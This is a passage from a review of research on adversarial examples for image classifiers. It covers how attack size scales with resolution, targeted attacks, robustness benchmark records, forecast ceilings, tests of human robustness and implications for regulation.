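| Food-30: length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB: γ | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| ResynthDB: length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

As image resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, γ fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions rises.

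Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on how the perturbation is measured. The most robust network on Food-30 was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every size. Its γ fell from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ at 400, so the change to a typical entry dropped from 4.5 steps to 1.9. But the larger images had 39 times as many entries, and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, so they were harder to attack by that measure. For some networks both measures fell. An undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB needed a length of about 0.29 at 64 pixels and 0.16 at 400.

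γ is the fairer measure for comparing images of different sizes, because merely enlarging an image multiplies the length but leaves the best possible γ unchanged. If the Food-30 network had kept its robustness per pixel, the length would have risen to about 12.

The networks for larger images were easier to attack, but higher resolution didn't make this unavoidable. A classifier could average a 256-pixel photograph in blocks of 4 by 4 and pass the result to the network for 64-pixel images. Averaging can't increase γ. If the small network works as well on averaged images as on the interpolated ones it was trained on, an attacker needs a γ of at least 316 millionths on Food-30, compared with the 87 that was enough against the network for 256-pixel images. However, the networks for small images usually made more errors without an attack, so the high-resolution networks could still be right more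 often overall against very weak attacks.

The adversarial training may have been weaker for large images, because it used at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If 0.01 is the ℓ2 length of a step, as is usual for this attack, no training example moved more than 2. That distance is a γ of 326 millionths at 64 pixels, close to what the ResNet-50 on Food-30 withstood, but only 8 millionths at 400 pixels. Weaker training can't be the whole explanation, since γ also fell for undefended networks, but a defence with a fixed budget per pixel might have held up better.

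The steepest fall, on ResynthDB, is also the least relevant to ordinary photographs, because the task is to tell one image generator from another, which depends on faint traces rather than on what the picture shows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that weak cues amplify the effect.

### Aiming for a particular label

An attacker may want a specific wrong answer, such as "pizza" for every dish. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. They assume that the classifier gives every label at least some fixed share V₀ of the cube. Expanding the target label's region by √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is enough to make it cover half of the cube, after which the usual argument applies. For V₀ of one thirtieth, this extra distance is 1.04 in any number of dimensions. At a fixed γ the rest of the distance grows like √n, so the extra distance becomes a negligible fraction of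 the total as n grows.

The guarantee still contains U, so it is vacuous for photographs too. The assumption about V₀ is also doubtful. The argument for it is that an accurate classifier must give each class a fair share of the cube. But photographs fill almost none of the cube, so a classifier could be perfectly accurate on them while giving nearly all images of random static the same label.

In the experiments, targeted attacks on VegSeed needed on average 3.8 times the γ of untargeted ones at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB it fell at first from 3.5 but ended at 3.9, which the researchers attributed to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. The falling ratios agree with the theorem's prediction, but the extra distance a targeted attack needs doesn't stay constant. On Food-30 it grew from 1.7 to 3.2.

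### Gradients that grow with the image

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the data or the networks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues had already argued that it lies in the networks, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). A unit that adds up n inputs normally starts with random weights of size about 1/√n, which keep the sum at a steady scale. An attacker who moves every input by t in the direction of its weight changes the sum by about n × t/√n, or t√n. The change per input needed to shift the sum by a fixed amount therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and γ shrinks like 1/n, while the ℓ2 length of the whole change stays the same. They proved this for most common architectures before training, and found in experiments that vulnerability still grows with n after ordinary training.

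Between 64 and 400 pixels, this predicts that γ falls by a factor of 39 while the length stays the same. The undefended MobileNet on Food-30 comes close to this prediction, with a length of 0.39 at 64 pixels and 0.46 at 400. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lies between this prediction and constant robustness per pixel.

One of the four architectures fits the explanation less well. It uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, and resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder's input stays the same size. Yet on Food-30 the γ that fooled its undefended version still fell from 4.0 to 0.6 millionths as the original images grew. This is probably because an attacker can make only coarse changes to a 64-pixel image but can also add fine patterns to a larger one.

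If the networks cause the problem, better training should help, and in two other studies it did. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Strong enough adversarial training removed the effect of image size, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every resolution. They also used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes. On these, adversarial training achieved a better trade-off at the full 256 pixels a side than on shrunken copies, the opposite of what one would expect from the averaging argument for the networks of 2026. However, their attacks were tiny, about a fifth of a step per entry.

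*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports a similar benefit for realistic attacks. The researchers trained networks on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and tested them at other sizes without retraining. Under ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, which give an attacker at least as much power in a larger image, the best network correctly classified 53.0% of photographs at 192 pixels, 56.1% at 224, 57.3% at 256 and 56.6% at 320. Under changes of 8/255, accuracy also peaked at 256 pixels, but at 320 it was lower than at 224.

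## Robust models and human vision as evidence about the limits

One robust classifier is enough to show that an inevitability theorem doesn't apply to a given set of images. The obvious candidates are adversarially trained networks, which researchers have tested in the same way for years, and people, whom most researchers assume to be robust.

### The rise since 2018

The public ranking RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also lists the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced each network. The table shows the successive records on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported the figures in the last row, which appear to be the highest published so far.

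| Year | New in the training | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial examples | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | A larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 95.8% | 75.0% |

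An ordinary network on the same ranking is 94.8% accurate without an attack and 0.0% accurate under one.

These figures are upper bounds on the true robustness, because a better attack may find errors that AutoAttack misses. An add-on called MeanSparse seemed to raise the 2024 network's accuracy under attack to 75.3%, but an attack adapted to the add-on cut it to 73.1%, slightly less than the network had scored without MeanSparse. Another defence's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2%.

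On ImageNet, the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the top-ranked network has 62.1% accuracy under attack and 78.8% without one. That network also uses MeanSparse, and the 62.1% comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be too high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

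### What the gains rule out

The network in the last row misclassifies 4.2% of unperturbed test images and 25.0% of attacked ones. Barring sampling error and missed attacks, no correct theorem can imply a risk above 25% for every CIFAR-10 classifier with a 4.2% error rate. The best network in 2018 ruled out only claims of a risk above 56%.

The estimates from half-spaces had already put the unavoidable risk much lower, at about 6% for a classifier with a 5% error rate. But nobody knows how to train classifiers with those error regions. The networks show that learning from examples can reach at least 75% robust accuracy, which is evidence against the view that robust classifiers exist only in theory.

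They are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since both rose together. But when Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones, none was as accurate as the best ordinary network on the same dataset. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same architecture.

The newest network on the ranking dates from 2024. Even if progress stopped, that would not prove that networks had reached a limit, because a limit applies to every possible classifier, including those nobody has tried. A plateau could instead result from how researchers train their networks. When Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer with SGD, the algorithm normally used for robust convolutional networks, it reached only 75.1% accuracy without an attack. When they used Lion, it reached 94.4% without an attack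 and 71.3% under attack.

The training data mattered just as much. Under a slightly weaker attack, the transformer was 56.9% accurate when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 photographs and 73.8% accurate when nine out of ten training images came from a diffusion model. Someone who saw only the lower figure could have concluded that geometry made higher accuracy impossible, when the model needed more data.

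### A forecast ceiling of 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict where the rise would end. They trained eight convolutional networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the loss, which combines performance with and without an attack, to the formula

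L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which the researchers measured by how closely the images' statistics match those of real ones. For perfect synthetic images the fit gives E = 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack.

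The formula predicted the loss well on two datasets that they had left out of the fit. It also suggested that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters then beat it by about a point with the same training compute. Their largest network set the 2024 record in the table.

The ceiling is much less certain. They estimate that reaching human accuracy, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The 2024 record took a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends the curve to nearly a billion times more computation. A more complicated formula, fitted to more of the data, gives E = 0.52.

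Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, but E describes only one family of networks trained in one way. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest otherwise, at least for the training set, where the classes are far enough apart for some classifier to be robust on nearly every image.

The record has risen by 1.3 points since 2024. That fits a forecast of slow growth but is weak evidence about where the growth will end. The new record-holder is also a transformer, which the fitted curve doesn't cover.

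### When an attack changes the picture

To find out why the ceiling might lie below 100%, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. They labelled about 64% correctly. If people would also label the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The three did considerably better on the unperturbed versions, so the attack caused most of their mistakes.

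Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer recognisably shows its original class. They used the language model GPT-4 as a fourth rater and counted an image as valid if two raters, or one confident person, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object.

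At 8/255, small perturbations sometimes change the true label, so the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions no longer agree. The benchmark uses the corrupted-instance definition. If an attack turns a horse into a convincing dog, a classifier that answers "dog" agrees with people, but the benchmark counts that answer as a failure. Leaving out the invalid images raises the 2024 network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%, so most of its failures are real.

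The human figure of 90.5% is close to the forecast ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both.

 

But the human figure comes from three raters, all on the research team, who judged images designed to fool one particular network. The network had misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so many of them were already difficult.

### Are people robust?

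People usually see no difference between a photograph and its adversarial copy, which seems to prove that a robust classifier exists. Fawzi and colleagues used this premise to argue that no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images.

But those perturbations target networks, and nobody can follow the gradients of a person's visual system to aim one at a person. A perturbation aimed at a network may be little better than a random one at fooling a person, and random perturbations have to be far larger than well-aimed ones to cause errors. People could therefore resist nearly everything that fools networks and still be vulnerable to perturbations aimed at human vision.

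Some attacks on networks also work on people. Bartoldson and colleagues review the earlier experiments. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that images made to fool ordinary networks also fooled people, but only when they had limited time to look. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm could change how people classified ImageNet photographs. These perturbations worked better when computed on a robust network, and extra viewing time did not always help people resist them.

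Viewing time matters for the theorems because it affects whether a person's answer counts as an error. If someone glimpses a perturbed picture of a cat and says "dog", then looks longer and says "cat", the first answer was an error by that person's own standard. Human vision at a glance therefore has adversarial examples. If people still see a dog after looking for as long as they like, theperturbation has changed the true label, because people supply the true labels. Their answer is then not an error in the error-region sense, so unhurried human vision is almost automatically robust under that definition.

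Fawzi and colleagues' theorem applies to any change of answer, and by that standard the premise that people are robust is weaker. Perturbations of 8/255 made about 7% of CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable or misleading to people, although they were designed to fool a network. An attack designed to fool people would be at least as effective, so these experiments give an upper bound on human robustness but no lower bound.

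Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found only a limited resemblance between robust networks and human vision, so an attack on a robust network may not be a good substitute for an attack on a person. They used BigGAN to make 1,008 images, each tuned so that two robust ImageNet networks favoured different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit.

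On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The design forced the networks' average to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and every participant had to choose one of them. People could still have agreed with one network much more often than with the others, but they didn't.

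A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training has therefore not made networks classify images as people do. But the images were not small perturbations of photographs, so the experiment doesn't measure how robust people are.

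### "Exponential misalignment"

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that networks are fragile because they accept far too many images as members of each class. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. To sample this set, they start from random static and follow the network's gradients until its confidence passes 90%.

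They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ of the samples along their principal components:

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

One method gives a dimension of 1 if the samples vary along a single direction and n if they vary equally along all n directions. The other compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. With a limited number of samples, the second method gives only a lower bound on the dimension of high-dimensional sets.

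On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. The image encoder CLIP produced a similarly large set even for a meaningless string of letters.

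Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject. Each class then fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones confidently accepted sets of images with lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250. A few samples from a network with 71% accuracy under attack looked like a horse, a dog and a deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like static.

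They contrast this explanation with the concentration theorems, in which adversarial examples result from the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. Training can't change either of these, but a different training method could reduce the dimension of a network's classes.

Dimension is a poor proxy for volume, though, because the participation ratio doesn't change when a set shrinks uniformly. Static confined to a cube of side 0.1 has a participation ratio of 3,072, the same as static that fills the whole cube of pixel values, but it occupies 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume.

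The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 describes only the photographs in a dataset, and people recognise images outside it. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any small amount of static is added, so the set of images that people call cats extends in all 3,072 directions too.

The sampling method probably also inflates the networks' dimension figures. The search starts from static, and an ordinary network confidently classifies static as a cat after only a slight change, so the samples have nearly the same dimension as the static. If the search started from single-colour images, which vary in only three numbers, and again changed them only slightly, the participation ratio would be close to 3. With a robust network, the search has to change the images more, so part of the correlation between dimension and robustness may come from the method.

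Salvatore and colleagues also work out a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The final distance is therefore about 7, which is about four times the length of a perturbation that changes every entry by 8/255. The simplified case reproduces the trend but not the size of real adversarial perturbations.

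Measuring volume directly would be more informative, because the inequality for the cube applies to sets of any shape. If a network's "cat" region filled only 10⁻¹⁰ of the cube, at least half of all static images would lie within a distance of 2.5 from it. Because photographs make up almost none of the cube, this would not show how close they are to the region.

### What regulators should make of the theorems

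Bastounis and colleagues conclude in their survey that current theory gives a plausible high-level explanation of why classifiers are so vulnerable. They acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practice, and expect future theorems to make more realistic assumptions. They compare adversarial examples to optical illusions, and expect some trade-off between accuracy and robustness because reducing a detailed picture to a single label loses information.

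Other researchers, including Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Prescott and colleagues, and Pal and colleagues, doubt that the theorems apply to photographs at all. Measurements on small images support their doubts. The best CIFAR-10 network loses about 21 points of accuracy under attack, while concentration makes a loss of only about one point unavoidable.

The survey also covers theorems to which this objection doesn't apply, because they restrict the network instead of assuming concentrated data. In one, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić fix a network's depth and layer sizes and construct well-separated data on which every accurate network of that shape is unstable. A larger network can be both accurate and stable on the same data. This explains how vulnerability could persist without concentration, but only for specially constructed data, and the vulnerability comes from the choice of network.

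Bastounis and colleagues also argue that regulations that demand reliability in general terms, without numbers, must take the inevitability results into account. As an example, they quote amendments to the European Union's AI Act, adopted by the European Parliament in June 2023, that require high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. If every classifier has adversarial examples, no developer can satisfy the strictest interpretation of such a rule.

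The case for putting numbers in a rule is strong even if the theorems don't apply to photographs. The top ImageNet network on the public ranking fails on 38% of photographs when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. An enforceable rule has to specify the type and size of the perturbation and an acceptable failure rate. It also has to require testing with deliberate attacks because, according to the survey, random perturbations rarely expose the weakness. The theorems matter more for how strict the rule could eventually become. A regulator could keep lowering the permitted failure rate as networks improve, unless they reached a limit that holds for real images.
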